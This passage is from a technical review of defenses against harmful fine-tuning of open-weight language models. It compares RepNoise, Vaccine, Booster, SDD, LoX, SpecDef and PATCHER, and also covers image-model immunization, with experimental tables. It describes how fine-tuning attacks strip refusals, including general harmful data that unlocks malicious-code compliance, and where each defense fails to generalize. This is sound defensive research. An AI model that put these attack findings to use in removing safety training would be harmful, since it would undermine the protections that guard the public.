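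Those features could be signs of harmful content in general or specific to BeaverTails. Pairing each harmful answer with a refusal of the same question should help, because the question's format then can't distinguish the two. But the changes can still depend on a combination, such as compliance in reply to a short BeaverTails question. Training includes no harmful compliance in any other setting, so a change that works only for that combination lowers the loss as much as a general one would. A language model's activations on an answer also depend on the question before it, so a new kind of question can alter them even if the answer stays the same.

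This explanation is inferred from the form of the loss, and Rosati and colleagues did not demonstrate it. It fits their theory, which covers only inputs drawn from the attacker's dataset D. Part of their direct evidence that RepNoise removes harmful information is also specific to BeaverTails. They trained probes, simple classifiers that use the model's activations to distinguish harmful from harmless text, on 15,000 BeaverTails examples. The probes did worse on the RepNoise model than on the original, but this doesn't show whether they would also have done worse on HEx-PHI.

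*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) suggests that RepNoise may instead work by reducing curvature, which is how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the weights move. This would explain why the RepNoise model initially became less resistant when combined with SpecDef, another defense. Even if this explanation is right, the defense could be just as narrow, because curvature depends on the data used to compute the loss, and reducing it on one harmful dataset does not necessarily reduce it on another.

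Measuring how far the defense moves the representations of each kind of text could test the explanation. *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) introduced a suitable measure for other defenses. The experimenters took 159 harmful behaviors from HarmBench and made versions of each prompt and response with random capitalization or in one of five other languages. They divided the distance a defense moved the representations of each altered text by the distance it moved those of the original, kept the lowest ratio for each behavior, and averaged over behaviors and layers. A result near 1 means that the defense moves the altered text about as far as the original, while a result near 0 means that it barely moves some of the altered text.

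The same comparison for a BeaverTails-defended RepNoise model could use withheld BeaverTails categories, HEx-PHI and DecodingTrust in place of the altered text. If the explanation is right, the ratio should be close to 1 for the withheld categories and much lower for the other two. If the defense moved HEx-PHI text just as far and the attack still succeeded, the explanation would be wrong. Rewriting BeaverTails questions in HEx-PHI's format, without changing their content, would show how much of the gap comes from format.

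### Harmful training that crosses domains

Harmful fine-tuning in one domain can undo refusals in another. So if protection covers only the domains in the defense data, even a defender worried only about malware cannot safely train on malware requests alone.

Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, tested this on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a model for writing code. They fine-tuned separate copies on three harmful datasets of 300 examples each, with the same training settings. Two contained harmful code requests, and the third contained general harmful instructions with compliant answers. They measured how often each copy complied with requests from three harmful-code benchmarks.

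All three datasets weakened the model's refusals, and the general one weakened them most on every benchmark. Fine-tuning on the general examples raised compliance from 8.08% to 98.48% on the cybersecurity part of HarmBench, from 30.70% to 91.63% on MalwareBench, and from 25.84% to 97.19% on RMCBench.

The result shows that an attacker who wants malicious code doesn't need any examples of it. Together with RepNoise's failures, this means that a model immunized only against harmful code data could lose its refusals about code after fine-tuning on general instructions that the defender had no reason to include. The result doesn't prove that general data is always more dangerous than specialized data, because the datasets also differ in how they were written.

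The difference probably arises because an attacker has to remove one general behavior, refusal, which protects every domain at once, while RepNoise has to disrupt the representations of each kind of harmful text the attacker might use. Tian and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activations of three models. After the attack, the classifiers could still separate harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, even though the models now complied with nearly all the harmful ones. The models could apparently still recognize harmful requests but no longer refused them. Rosati and colleagues' probes also suggest this, since attacking Llama-2-7b-Chat didn't make its activations any more informative about harm.

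Tian and colleagues did not test RepNoise, so nobody has shown this difference on a single model. They tested Vaccine, a defense that, before fine-tuning, trains a model to tolerate shifts in its internal activations. After training on the general examples, compliance averaged 93.92% with Vaccine and 95.08% without it across five models and the three benchmarks. Their own defense lowered the average to 23.05%, but it adds safety training to every fine-tuning step, so it can't protect published weights.

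### A sharp limit or a gradual decline

Some protection can extend beyond the defense data, so the view that it stops there is not literally true. The DecodingTrust defense kept some of its effect against BeaverTails attacks, and protection declines more gradually with a newer method.

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) proposed a defense called PATCHER, which works on the model's weights instead of its representations. The defender simulates a few hundred steps of harmful fine-tuning and records the total change in the weights. They then train the model to keep refusing with that change added, and repeat the cycle. Both the simulated attacks and the safety training used BeaverTails.

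The experimenters attacked a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with data from three sources: a separate part of BeaverTails; PKU-SafeRLHF, a later collection by some of the same researchers; and Toxic-DPO, which is unrelated. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests from three test sets that the model answered harmfully after each attack. In each cell, the first figure is for ordinary safety training and the second is for PATCHER.

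| Attack data | AdvBench requests | BeaverTails requests | HEx-PHI requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BeaverTails | 56.0, 18.2 | 38.8, 18.1 | 58.6, 26.5 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 70.4, 37.1 | 29.8, 18.8 | 66.6, 47.8 |
| Toxic-DPO | 76.1, 71.4 | 25.2, 15.7 | 71.1, 57.3 |

On AdvBench, another collection of harmful instructions, PATCHER cut the rate of harmful answers by about two thirds when the attack data came from BeaverTails, by about half with PKU-SafeRLHF, and by only 6% with Toxic-DPO. Protection weakened much less on BeaverTails requests, where PATCHER still removed more than a third of the harmful answers after the Toxic-DPO attack. How far protection seems to extend therefore depends on the test questions as well as the attack data, and it seems to extend furthest when the questions come from the defender's own dataset.

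Each average covers five runs, so these figures are steadier than the RepNoise ones. However, the standard attack was fairly mild, with four harmless math problems for every harmful example. PATCHER also defends the weights directly, so its results don't show that a representation-level method would decline in the same way.

Other recent papers also describe distance from the defense data as a weakness. Nguyen and colleagues caution that their method may protect less well against harms that differ substantially from the sample used to train it, which fits what Li and colleagues found for other immunization methods. In a May survey, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) judge that RepNoise generalizes only to types of harm within its training distribution and that even minor shifts can make it nearly ineffective. They report no new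 test of this in their discussion of RepNoise, so their judgment is an outside interpretation of existing evidence.

The same survey notes that Vaccine and Booster, two other defenses applied before fine-tuning, also lack systematic tests against attack data from outside the defender's distribution. RepNoise therefore has a poor reputation on this point partly because its developers tested for the problem and published the results. The PATCHER experiments have since tested Vaccine and Booster against all three attack datasets. Neither did better than ordinary safety training even when the attack data came from BeaverTails, so they had no measurable protection that could transfer to the other two datasets.

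## The view that a defense should not need harmful data

If a defense protects against little beyond the kind of harmful data it was trained on, one response is to build defenses that use no harmful data. A method that never trains on harmful text can't overfit to one collection of it, so an attacker should gain nothing by switching to another. The defender also doesn't have to guess which harms an attacker will care about.

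Several groups have worked towards defenses that don't need harmful data. In *Vaccine*, Huang, Hu and Liu (2024) asked how a company could prepare a model for harmful fine-tuning without knowing what data its customers would upload. In *LoX*, Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025) strengthened a model's existing safety training by arithmetic on its weights, with no further training. In February 2026, a team that included several of the RepNoise researchers introduced SpecDef in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*. SpecDef changes the weights so that later training on any data becomes slow or unstable.

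The main objection is that a defense needs some way to distinguish harmful training, which it should block, from harmless training, which it should allow. Harmful examples provide this distinction directly. Without them, it has to come from somewhere else, or the defense will block both. The three researchers behind *Vaccine* soon moved back towards harmful data. With two colleagues, they argued in *Booster* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) that safe answers to harmful prompts may not be enough to counter an attack, and they added harmful answers to the defense data.

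### How much harmful data each method needs

RepNoise has the most demanding data requirements because its mask compares a harmful and a safe answer to the same question. The version of TAR for hazardous knowledge needs only a collection of hazardous text, since the defender trains the model to keep its predictions on that text as uncertain as possible after a simulated attack. For the refusal version, Tamirisa and colleagues needed pairs, because the loss compares a refusal with a harmful answer to the same prompt.

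Booster needs harmful answers but not pairs. Its loss is

loss = f(w) + λ × [h(w) − h(w′)]

where w stands for the weights, f is the loss on safe answers, h is the loss on harmful answers, and w′ is the weights after one simulated step of harmful training. The bracket measures how much the model would learn from that step, and λ sets how strongly the defense discourages it. Since f and h are averages over two separate datasets, the program never has to match a harmful answer with a safe one.

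Vaccine uses harmful prompts with safe answers. Self-Degraded Defense (SDD; Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) does so in a looser sense, training models to reply to harmful prompts with good answers to unrelated questions.

| Harmful material in the defense step | Method | What the defender used |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paired harmful and safe answers | RepNoise | 10,000 BeaverTails pairs for question answering |
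| Paired harmful and safe answers | TAR, for refusals | Pairs from a dataset that Anthropic published |
| Harmful text without pairs | TAR, for hazardous knowledge | Text on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity |
| Harmful text without pairs | Booster | 5,000 harmful prompts with safe answers and 5,000 with harmful answers |
| Harmful prompts only | Vaccine | BeaverTails prompts with safe answers |
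| Harmful prompts only | SDD | 8,000 harmful prompts with irrelevant answers |
| None | LoX | The model's weights before and after safety training |
| None | SpecDef | The model's weights |

The field has not moved steadily toward the methods lower in this table, since newer methods such as that of Nguyen and colleagues still use harmful examples. A defender who uses Vaccine or SDD does not need harmful answers, but still has to choose which harmful prompts to include, and so which kinds of harm to cover. For this reason, Chen and colleagues sampled equally from 14 categories of harm.

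### Training without harmful answers

Huang, Hu and Liu developed Vaccine after an experiment with Llama 2. They gave the model safety training, fine-tuned it on mixtures of harmless and harmful examples, and measured how far its activations on the safety-training examples moved. The more harmful examples the mixture contained, the further the activations moved. The researchers call this movement harmful embedding drift and suspect that it causes fine-tuned models to stop refusing.

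Vaccine therefore adds artificial drift during safety training, so that the model learns to give the safe answer in spite of it. At every layer l, the training program adds a disturbance ε to the activations. The objective is

min over w, max over ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ: (1/N) × Σ L(x, y; w, ε)

In this formula, x is a harmful prompt, y is its safe answer, L is the ordinary training loss with the disturbance in place, and the sum runs over all N examples. The inner part is a search for the disturbance that makes the safe answers least probable, subject to a limit ρ on its total size across all layers. The outer part adjusts the weights to make the safe answers probable despite this disturbance.

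Solving the inner part exactly would take too long, so the program approximates it in a single step:

ε at layer l = ρ × (g at layer l) / ‖g‖

where g is the slope of the loss with respect to the activations, and ‖g‖ is its length over all layers together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has two layers with one activation each, that the slopes are 0.3 and 0.4, and that ρ is 2. The length of g is 0.5, so the disturbances are 1.2 and 1.6, and together they raise the loss by about 1.2 × 0.3 + 1.6 × 0.4 = 1.0. No other disturbance of the same size would raise it more, to a first approximation. The program then runs the example again with the disturbance in place and updates the weights, so each training step takes about twice as long as usual. A follow-up method, *Targeted Vaccine* (2024), reduces memory use by disturbing only some of the layers.

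Vaccine runs before fine-tuning and was designed for companies that fine-tune models for their customers. The customer chooses the data but not the learning rate, and the company can screen out uploads that are mostly harmful. In the main tests, the customer uploaded 1,000 examples for classifying the sentiment of movie reviews, with some harmful BeaverTails examples among them. When 5% were harmful, the Vaccine model answered 42.8% of harmful questions unsafely, compared with 52.6% for a model with ordinary safety training. At 20% harmful, the gap narrowed to 56.6% against 60.0%. The Vaccine model did not refuse reliably even when the upload contained no harmful examples, answering 42.4% of the questions unsafely.

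Rosati and colleagues tested Vaccine under much harsher conditions, with an attacker who trains Llama-2-7b-Chat only on harmful examples. The table gives harmfulness scores from their main comparison for two values of ρ.

| Attack | No defense | Vaccine, ρ = 1 | Vaccine, ρ = 10 | RepNoise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest rate, 1,000 examples | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Lowest rate, 10,000 examples | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
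| Highest rate, 1,000 examples | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.11 |
| Highest rate, 10,000 examples | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.12 |

Vaccine helped against the mildest attack and failed against the others. Raising ρ tenfold made no real difference. Against toxic-text attacks, Vaccine scored 0.46 at the lowest rate, slightly worse than no defense at 0.40. RepNoise had an advantage in this comparison because its defender had the attacker's own examples, but that doesn't explain why Vaccine did no better than an undefended model. More likely, Vaccine prepares a model for limited drift, and a long attack using only harmful data exceeds that limit. In Vaccine's own tests, the benefit shrank as the share of harmful examples grew, which fits this explanation.

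SDD's designers accept that an attacker can remove a model's refusals and aim instead to make the resulting model useless. They took harmful prompts from BeaverTails and paired each with a randomly chosen answer from two collections of ordinary instructions, so that a question about bullying a child might get a short biography of J. K. Rowling. If a program found the prompt and answer too similar in meaning, it drew a new answer. The defender then fine-tunes the model on these pairs in the usual way.

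Chen and colleagues reason that harmful fine-tuning makes harmful answers more probable and whatever the model would have said before less probable. An ordinary model would have refused, but an SDD model would have given a well-written, informative answer, so the attack should damage its ability to write such answers at all. They support this with a theorem showing that such a decline can happen in a simplified model under certain conditions. Experiments are needed to establish whether it happens in a real language model.

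They attacked two Llama 2 models with 10, 50 and 100 harmful examples from AdvBench, a different dataset from BeaverTails, which supplied the SDD prompts. The table shows the percentage of answers that received the highest rating for harm.

| Model | Before attack | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.3 | 50.0 | 80.3 | 80.0 |
| The same with SDD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
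| The same with TAR | 3.3 | 56.7 | 33.3 | 60.0 |
| Llama 2 without safety training | 26.7 | 56.7 | 46.7 | 43.3 |
| The same with SDD | 15.1 | 15.1 | 21.2 | 18.1 |
| The same with Targeted Vaccine | 16.6 | 33.3 | 46.7 | 26.7 |
| The same with Booster | 0 | 66.7 | 60.0 | 53.3 |

These are good results for a method that uses no harmful answers, and Booster, which does use them, did worse than no defense. The tests were probably small, though. Many of the percentages are whole multiples of a thirtieth, which suggests about 30 questions, so a gap of ten points could be three answers. Chen and colleagues also point out that a rate of zero doesn't mean every answer was harmless, because the rate counts only answers given the worst rating. Even before the attack, the SDD chat model's answers had an average harm score of 2.14, compared with 1.06 for the original's. This may be because the judge rated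 irrelevant answers as less safe than refusals.

After the attack, the SDD chat model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 47.0% to 29.3%, close to the 25% that guessing would give. Harmless fine-tuning left it at 49.1%. The theory predicts this pattern, but the comparison lacks an undefended model after the same attack, so some of the decline might have happened without SDD. If SDD did cause the decline, it could also harm honest users. Tamirisa and colleagues warn that an honest user of a TAR model could ruin it by accidentally including some hazardous text in the training data, and the same would presumably apply to SDD.

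### Amplifying earlier safety training

LoX subtracts a model's original weights from its weights after safety training, which gives the change that safety training made. It then moves the safety-trained weights further in the main directions of that change. This takes only a few matrix operations and needs no examples or additional training.

The main directions come from a standard technique called singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into simple pieces. Each piece takes one direction in the input, multiplies it by a number called a singular value, and sends it to one direction in the output. The pieces with the largest singular values account for most of what the matrix does. Writing ΔW for the change from safety training, LoX computes

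new weights = original weights + ΔW + α × P(ΔW)

where P keeps only the part of ΔW that belongs to its k largest pieces, and α sets how far to go. Suppose that safety training changed a two-by-two matrix by

ΔW = [3, 0; 0, 0.1]

with the semicolon separating the rows. The singular values are 3 and 0.1. With k = 1 and α = 1.25, LoX adds 1.25 × 3 = 3.75 in the first position and nothing elsewhere, so the total change becomes [6.75, 0; 0, 0.1].

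Perin and colleagues chose this approach after finding that fine-tuning erodes those main directions. They gave Llama 2 safety training, fine-tuned it on math problems, and measured how much of the total weight change still lay in the main directions. The share fell in every case, and models that lost more of it tended to lose more of their safety. If a model starts further along those directions, fine-tuning has more to erode. Maps of the surrounding weights also suggested that LoX moves the model from a narrow safe region into a wider one.

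The main experiment used a Llama 2 model with 65,600 examples of safety training, k = 6 and α = 1.25. Perin and colleagues fine-tuned it in five ways and counted how many of 100 harmful AdvBench requests it then answered harmfully.

| Fine-tuning data | Without LoX | With LoX |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Math problems | 11% | 0% |
| Ordinary instructions (Dolly) | 52% | 7% |
| Ordinary instructions (Alpaca) | 32% | 9% |
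| An unconditionally obedient assistant | 84.3% | 42.3% |
| Harmful examples | 63% | 9% |

LoX reduced harmful answers after fine-tuning on each of the five datasets, with almost no loss of accuracy on the math problems. This is encouraging because the datasets varied and LoX was not adjusted to any of them. But only one dataset consisted of harmful examples, and it had about 100, a small fraction of the number used to attack RepNoise. When the model was fine-tuned on math problems at a high learning rate, it did no better with LoX than without it. On Mistral-7B with the same amount of safety training, LoX lowered harmful answers after fine-tuning on Alpaca only from 69% to 66%, and Perin and colleagues had to reduce α to 0.5 because larger values made the model produce nonsense.

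LoX also depends indirectly on harmful data. The safety training it amplifies used Anthropic's HH-RLHF, the collection of preferred and rejected answers that also supplied TAR's simulated attacks on refusals. When Perin and colleagues cut the safety training from 65,600 examples to 22,500, LoX became less effective against some attacks. After training on the obedient-assistant examples, the model given less safety training answered 81.3% of requests harmfully with LoX and 69.3% without it. They also chose k by testing how many pieces of ΔW the model needed to keep refusing harmful prompts.

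So LoX is data-free in the sense that its extra step uses no harmful text, and a developer who has already done safety training has nothing more to collect. LoX still relies on that earlier training to distinguish harmful from harmless. It might also miss types of harm that the safety-training data left out, although the experiments did not compare types the data covered with types it did not.

### Slowing all training

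SpecDef doesn't depend on earlier safety training, because it makes no distinction between harmful and harmless data. In gradient descent, the more sharply the loss curves, the smaller the steps have to be, because larger steps overshoot and increase the loss. SpecDef increases the curvature so much that any stable step is too small to accomplish anything.

The program picks a few layers, multiplies their largest singular values by a huge number, and inserts an extra layer beside each one to cancel the effect on the output. Take a layer with the weights

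W = [2, 0; 0, 1]

whose singular values are 2 and 1. Multiplying the first by 1,000 gives a new layer W′, and a compensating layer C follows it:

W′ = [2000, 0; 0, 1] and C = [0.001, 0; 0, 1]

For the input (1, 1), the original layer produces (2, 1). The new layer produces (2000, 1), which C turns back into (2, 1). C reverses the change for every other input too, so the model behaves exactly as before.

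Now suppose someone trains the outputs towards (3, 2), using half the squared error as the loss and holding the zeros fixed for simplicity. In the original layer, the curvature is 1 for each weight, so gradient descent is stable at any learning rate below 2. At a learning rate of 1, both outputs reach their targets in one step.

In the defended version, a small change to the 0.001 in C changes the first output by 2,000 times as much. The curvature for that weight is 2,000², or 4 million, which lowers the learning-rate limit to 2 / 4,000,000 = 0.0000005. At half that limit, the first output still reaches its target in one step, but the second is almost impossible to train because it needs about 1.1 million steps to cover half the distance. A learning rate above the limit would speed up the second output but make the first diverge.

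Practical optimizers such as AdamW, which the SpecDef experiments used, adjust the step for each weight but have the same difficulty. Early in training, AdamW moves a weight by roughly the learning rate, however steep the slope. At a learning rate of 0.00001, the first weight in C would go from 0.001 to 0.00101 and the output would move by 0.02, 2,000 times the effect of the same change in the original layer.

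The experimenters applied SpecDef to five randomly chosen layers of Meta's 2024 model Llama-3.1-8B, multiplying the 25 largest singular values in each. Treating ten layers of a model with 20 billion weights took less than 15 seconds. Even with a multiplier of one billion, scores on standard tests changed by no more than about one point.

They then fine-tuned the model on BeaverTails until its harmfulness score passed 0.6 or the model collapsed, meaning its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, had doubled. The table gives the average number of steps and average final score over three runs, at the lowest and highest of five learning rates.

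| Multiplier | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (no defense) | 293 steps, 0.62 | 40 steps, 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 33 steps, 0.67 | 10 steps, 0.25 |
| 10,000 | 13 steps, 0.62 | 10 steps, 0.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 steps, 0.04 | 10 steps, 0.03 |

With a multiplier of one million, all three runs collapsed almost immediately at every learning rate. Smaller multipliers were unreliable. At the lowest learning rate, a multiplier of 1,000 led to a harmful model in about a ninth of the usual steps, because the inflated values made the gradients larger without always making training unstable. The paper warns of this effect and recommends large multipliers.

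SpecDef has the strongest claim to be independent of the attacker's data, since its calculations involve no text. The experimenters also applied it to an image generator from which another method had removed nudity. After fine-tuning to restore nudity, the generator produced it in an average of 119 out of 205 images without SpecDef and in none with it.

The drawback of this independence is that SpecDef also slows training on harmless data, as the paper acknowledges, so it fails the trainability condition. The paper suggests that later versions might slow training only on chosen kinds of data, by matching those kinds with particular singular values. Finding those singular values would presumably require examples of the data to be blocked, so the defense would again depend on how well the examples cover the harmful data.

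SpecDef also can't make a model safer than it already is, because it leaves the outputs unchanged. In the paper's test on bioweapons-related knowledge, the experimenters started with a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had already been trained to remove that knowledge, using an unlearning method called ELM. That version scored 20.4% on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, below the 25% expected from guessing. With SpecDef's multiplier set to 10,000, attempts to restore the knowledge made the model collapse at every learning rate. The result is evidence for SpecDef combined with unlearning, which normally requires text about the subject to be removed.

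The paper also proves that an attacker with enough knowledge can undo any defense of this kind, though doing so increases the model's size linearly. It therefore recommends SpecDef for preventing accidental loss of safety training, not for stopping determined attackers.

### Noise without harmful examples

LoX and SpecDef work on the weights. RepNoise, Vaccine and the first stage of TAR's hazardous-knowledge version work on representations, and all three use harmful prompts or text. So without harmful data, no method in the ranking does anything close to what RepNoise does.

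Untargeted latent adversarial training comes closest to a defense that needs no harmful data. Latent adversarial training disturbs a model's activations while training it to behave well. In the targeted form, the disturbance pushes the model towards a particular bad answer, so the defender needs an example of one. In the untargeted form, the disturbance only has to make the good answer less probable. Vaccine's inner step fits the untargeted description, and both its designers and Rosati and colleagues tested Vaccine against harmful fine-tuning. The only harmful data Vaccine uses is its prompts.

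Vaccine's objective does not require harmful prompts. A defender could run the same procedure on ordinary questions and answers, which would make it a defense of representations that needs no harmful data. It might not protect refusals, however, because the model would not be trained to refuse while its representations are disturbed. Comparing this version with the original, under the attacks that Rosati and colleagues used, would show how much the harmful prompts contribute.

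A cruder option is to add random noise, which doesn't require calculating the worst case. Huang, Hu and Liu tested this in a variant of Vaccine that still used harmful prompts with safe answers. After fine-tuning, they measured both unsafe answers and accuracy on the sentiment task.

| Type of noise | Unsafe answers | Accuracy on the sentiment task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worst-case, ρ = 2 | 49.0% | 93.6% |
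| Random, variance 0.005 | 56.0% | 73.8% |
| Random, variance 0.1 | 37.2% | 56.4% |
| Random, variance 1 | 16.6% | 46.6% |

Random noise reduced unsafe answers substantially only when it was strong enough to ruin the model. At that strength, accuracy was 46.6%, no better than guessing on a task with two possible answers. This is probably because only some directions among a model's thousands of activations per token affect whether it refuses. Worst-case noise concentrates on those directions, while random noise spreads over all directions and damages everything else the model does.

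## Whether larger or more varied defense data closes the gap

RepNoise failed against HEx-PHI, but adding another 230 HEx-PHI examples to its defense data fixed the problem. The original data may have been missing something, in which case a larger or more varied collection should also protect against sources the defender has never seen. Or the defense may have overfit, learning peculiarities of its training examples instead of what makes them harmful. Each addition would then protect only against the source it came from.

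A defender could tell these apart by adding data and then attacking the model with something not in that data. Rosati and colleagues varied the number of examples within BeaverTails, which addresses only part of the question. Li and colleagues went further in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, but worked mostly with image models.

### More examples from one dataset

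The main BeaverTails defense used 10,000 paired examples. Rosati and colleagues also trained versions with 1,000, 2,500 and 5,000, and ran the usual six attacks on each. The table gives the harmfulness scores.

| Attack | 1,000 defense examples | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest rate, 1,000 examples | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Lowest rate, 10,000 examples | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Middle rate, 1,000 examples | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
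| Middle rate, 10,000 examples | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Highest rate, 1,000 examples | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.4 |
| Highest rate, 10,000 examples | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.00 |

When trained on 1,000 examples, the defense helped against the mildest attack, where an undefended model scores 0.47, and did little or nothing against the others. With 2,500 examples, it withstood every attack except the strongest, and with 5,000 it withstood them all. The attacker used examples the defender had not trained on, so this experiment tests the defense against more unseen BeaverTails data than the "Half" experiment, in which the attacker had only 5,000 examples.

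The 0.4 in the last column is odd because it is the only figure with one decimal place, and because a defense that stops an attack using 10,000 harmful examples should also stop one using 1,000 at the same learning rate. It may be a misprint for 0.04 or a real result from an unlucky run. When Rosati and colleagues trained the 10,000-example defense with three random seeds, the models scored 0.11, 0.75 and 0.77 after the strongest attack. That range is nearly as wide as the difference between 1,000 and 5,000 examples in the table. The two scores of 0.00 may again reflect gibberish.

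Larger datasets also meant more training. The defender made one pass through the data in batches of eight, so it updated the weights 125 times with 1,000 examples and 625 times with 5,000. A fair comparison would give the defender five passes through the smaller set. Rosati and colleagues did try a second pass with the 10,000-example set, and the score after the strongest attack rose from 0.12 to 0.78. Overfitting probably doesn't explain the rise, because the attacker in that test presumably used the defender's own examples, and an overfitted defense should do well against those. Doubling the defender's learning rate weakened the defense about as much (0.74), which suggests that the method is unstable.

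A larger defense set is also more likely to contain the attacker's questions, because BeaverTails repeats many questions with different answers. Nguyen and colleagues noticed such overlap between the defense, attack and test parts of the filtered BeaverTails sets used in earlier defense papers, so they built their own separate sets.

Despite these doubts, the size of the defense set clearly matters. A thousand examples are too few to protect a model even against other examples from the same dataset. Rosati and colleagues conclude that future work could improve the defense through "more extensive data collection and augmentation". More BeaverTails data may help against other BeaverTails examples, but it only represents that dataset more accurately. RepNoise had 10,000 examples when it failed against HEx-PHI, twice as many as it seems to have needed against unseen examples from its own dataset.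 If more data can close the gap, it therefore has to be data unlike BeaverTails.

### Four immunization methods with changed attack data

Li and colleagues tested how far immunization overfits. They immunized each model as the method's designers had, then changed one aspect of the attack at a time. The image experiments used harmless tasks, such as painting in a particular artist's style or recognizing types of car, in place of the harmful capability.

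The tests covered four methods. IMMA protects a text-to-image model. The defender starts with a model from which an artist's style has been erased, simulates an attacker trying to teach the style back, and adjusts the weights so that this training works poorly. MIMA does the same for several styles at once. CONDNUM protects an image classifier by compressing the features it computes for the harmful task into a few directions, which slows an attacker who trains a new classifier on those features. CLAMP changes how the model responds to training and aims to hold back the harmful task even over thousands of steps. It works on image generators, classifiers and language models.

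To compare such different systems, Li and colleagues use the similarity gap ratio, or SGR:

SGR = 100 × [U(unprotected) − U(immunized)] / U(unprotected)

where U is how well a model performs the harmful task after the attacker has fine-tuned it. An SGR of zero means that immunization made no difference, and a negative value means that the immunized model learned the task better than the unprotected one.

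IMMA's result for Van Gogh shows how the calculation works. One automatic measure of resemblance to a set of reference pictures gave 0.4883 for the unprotected model and 0.3521 for the immunized one, so

100 × (0.4883 − 0.3521) / 0.4883 = 27.9

Two other measures of resemblance gave 3.6 and 21.4, and the average of all three is 17.6. Even unrelated paintings resemble each other to some degree, so a score this far below 100 does not mean that the defense failed. The scores are useful for comparing different attacks on the same method and artist.

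The attacker in these experiments fine-tunes the model on twenty pictures with a caption that names the artist. In one variation, Li and colleagues used twenty pictures from a newer image generator with the same caption. In another, they used the original pictures with a caption that described the style without naming the artist. For Van Gogh, IMMA's SGR fell from 17.63 to 15.52 with the new pictures and to 6.46 with the new caption. The table gives averages over five artists, calculated from the paper's results.

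| Method | Attack data like the defender's | New pictures | Reworded caption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IMMA | 20.0 | 13.3 | 9.1 |
| CLAMP | 29.5 | 21.3 | 23.6 |

Both changes reduced protection for every artist under both methods. Some of the drops, including the one for Van Gogh with new pictures, are small enough to be due to chance, but protection fell in all twenty comparisons.

Both methods still gave some protection when the pictures or captions changed. IMMA lost about a third of its effect with new pictures and more than half with new captions, while CLAMP lost between a fifth and a third. So methods overfit to different degrees. Changing the captions usually did more damage to IMMA, and changing the pictures to CLAMP, so a defender who wanted more varied data would need to know which kind of variety the method lacked.

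### When the defender prepares for the change

The defender had trained on a single caption, so these results alone don't refute the view that broad data is sufficient. Li and colleagues therefore immunized the model with IMMA again, using five captions instead of one and dividing the same number of pictures among them. In each cell below, the first figure is the SGR when the attacker used a caption from the defender's set, and the second is the SGR after rewording.

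| Artist | One defense caption | Five defense captions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Van Gogh | 17.63, 6.46 | 20.04, 6.48 |
| Tyler Edlin | 18.62, 8.98 | 17.17, 10.00 |
| Kilian Eng | 21.80, 11.84 | 19.37, 12.80 |
| Thomas Kinkade | 18.43, 9.13 | 15.23, 4.41 |
| Kelly McKernan | 23.57, 9.26 | 22.08, 10.31 |

The extra captions made no real difference. After rewording, the average SGR was 8.8 with five captions and 9.1 with one.

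This is only weak evidence against the idea that variety cures overfitting, because all five of the defender's captions contained the artist's name. They varied the words around it, for example by calling the picture an artwork, a painting or an oil painting by Van Gogh. The attacker's reworded caption left the name out, a change that the defender's captions didn't cover.

Measurements inside the model suggest that the name was what mattered. Li and colleagues calculated how strongly the weight changes from immunization amplified different inputs in the layers where the image generator takes in information from the caption. The changes amplified the protected artist's name by a factor of 58 to 111, other artists' names in the same position in the same caption by a factor of 11 to 15, and random inputs by a factor of about one.

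One would expect this if a change made for one text spreads to another in proportion to their overlap, which may also explain RepNoise's narrowness. A caption with a different name shares most of the original's wording, and the defense has some effect on it. A description of brushstrokes and colors shares much less of that wording. The measurements come from a different kind of model and a different method, so they don't prove that RepNoise works this way, but they show that immunization can concentrate on a superficial marker of what it is supposed to block.

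Both sides can still cite the five-caption test as evidence. The defender expected rewording and trained for it, but still lost more than half of the protection. However, the defender never trained on a caption without the name, and might have done much better with a few. Settling this would require immunizing the model with several descriptions that omit the name, then attacking it with other such descriptions. Defenders can already learn from the test to find out what their defense responds to before collecting more data. In this case, measuring the amplification would have pointed to the missing captions.

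MIMA adds breadth in another way, by protecting several artists' styles together. Li and colleagues tested it on four groups of two or three artists. The average SGR was 20.8 with the original captions and 8.2 after rewording, a proportional loss at least as large as IMMA's. Covering more styles evidently didn't make the protection less dependent on wording. The same could be true of a harmful text dataset with many categories, such as BeaverTails, whose fourteen types of harm vary the content of the questions but not necessarily their phrasing or format.

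### Synthetic defense data

A defender who can't obtain real examples of a harmful capability might generate some. Li and colleagues tested this with CONDNUM. They gave an image generator only the names of the categories in a recognition task, such as particular models of car. They immunized one copy of a classifier with the resulting pictures and, for comparison, another with the real training photographs. The attacker then trained on real photographs.

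| Recognition task | SGR with real defense images | SGR with synthetic defense images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stanford Cars | 20.99 | 6.71 |
| VMMRdb-196 (vehicles) | 35.58 | 6.45 |
| Flowers-102 | 5.61 | −4.98 |

Replacing real images with synthetic ones for immunization removed about two thirds of the protection on Stanford Cars and more than four fifths on VMMRdb-196. On Flowers-102, where even real images had given little protection, the model immunized with synthetic images learned faster than an unprotected one.

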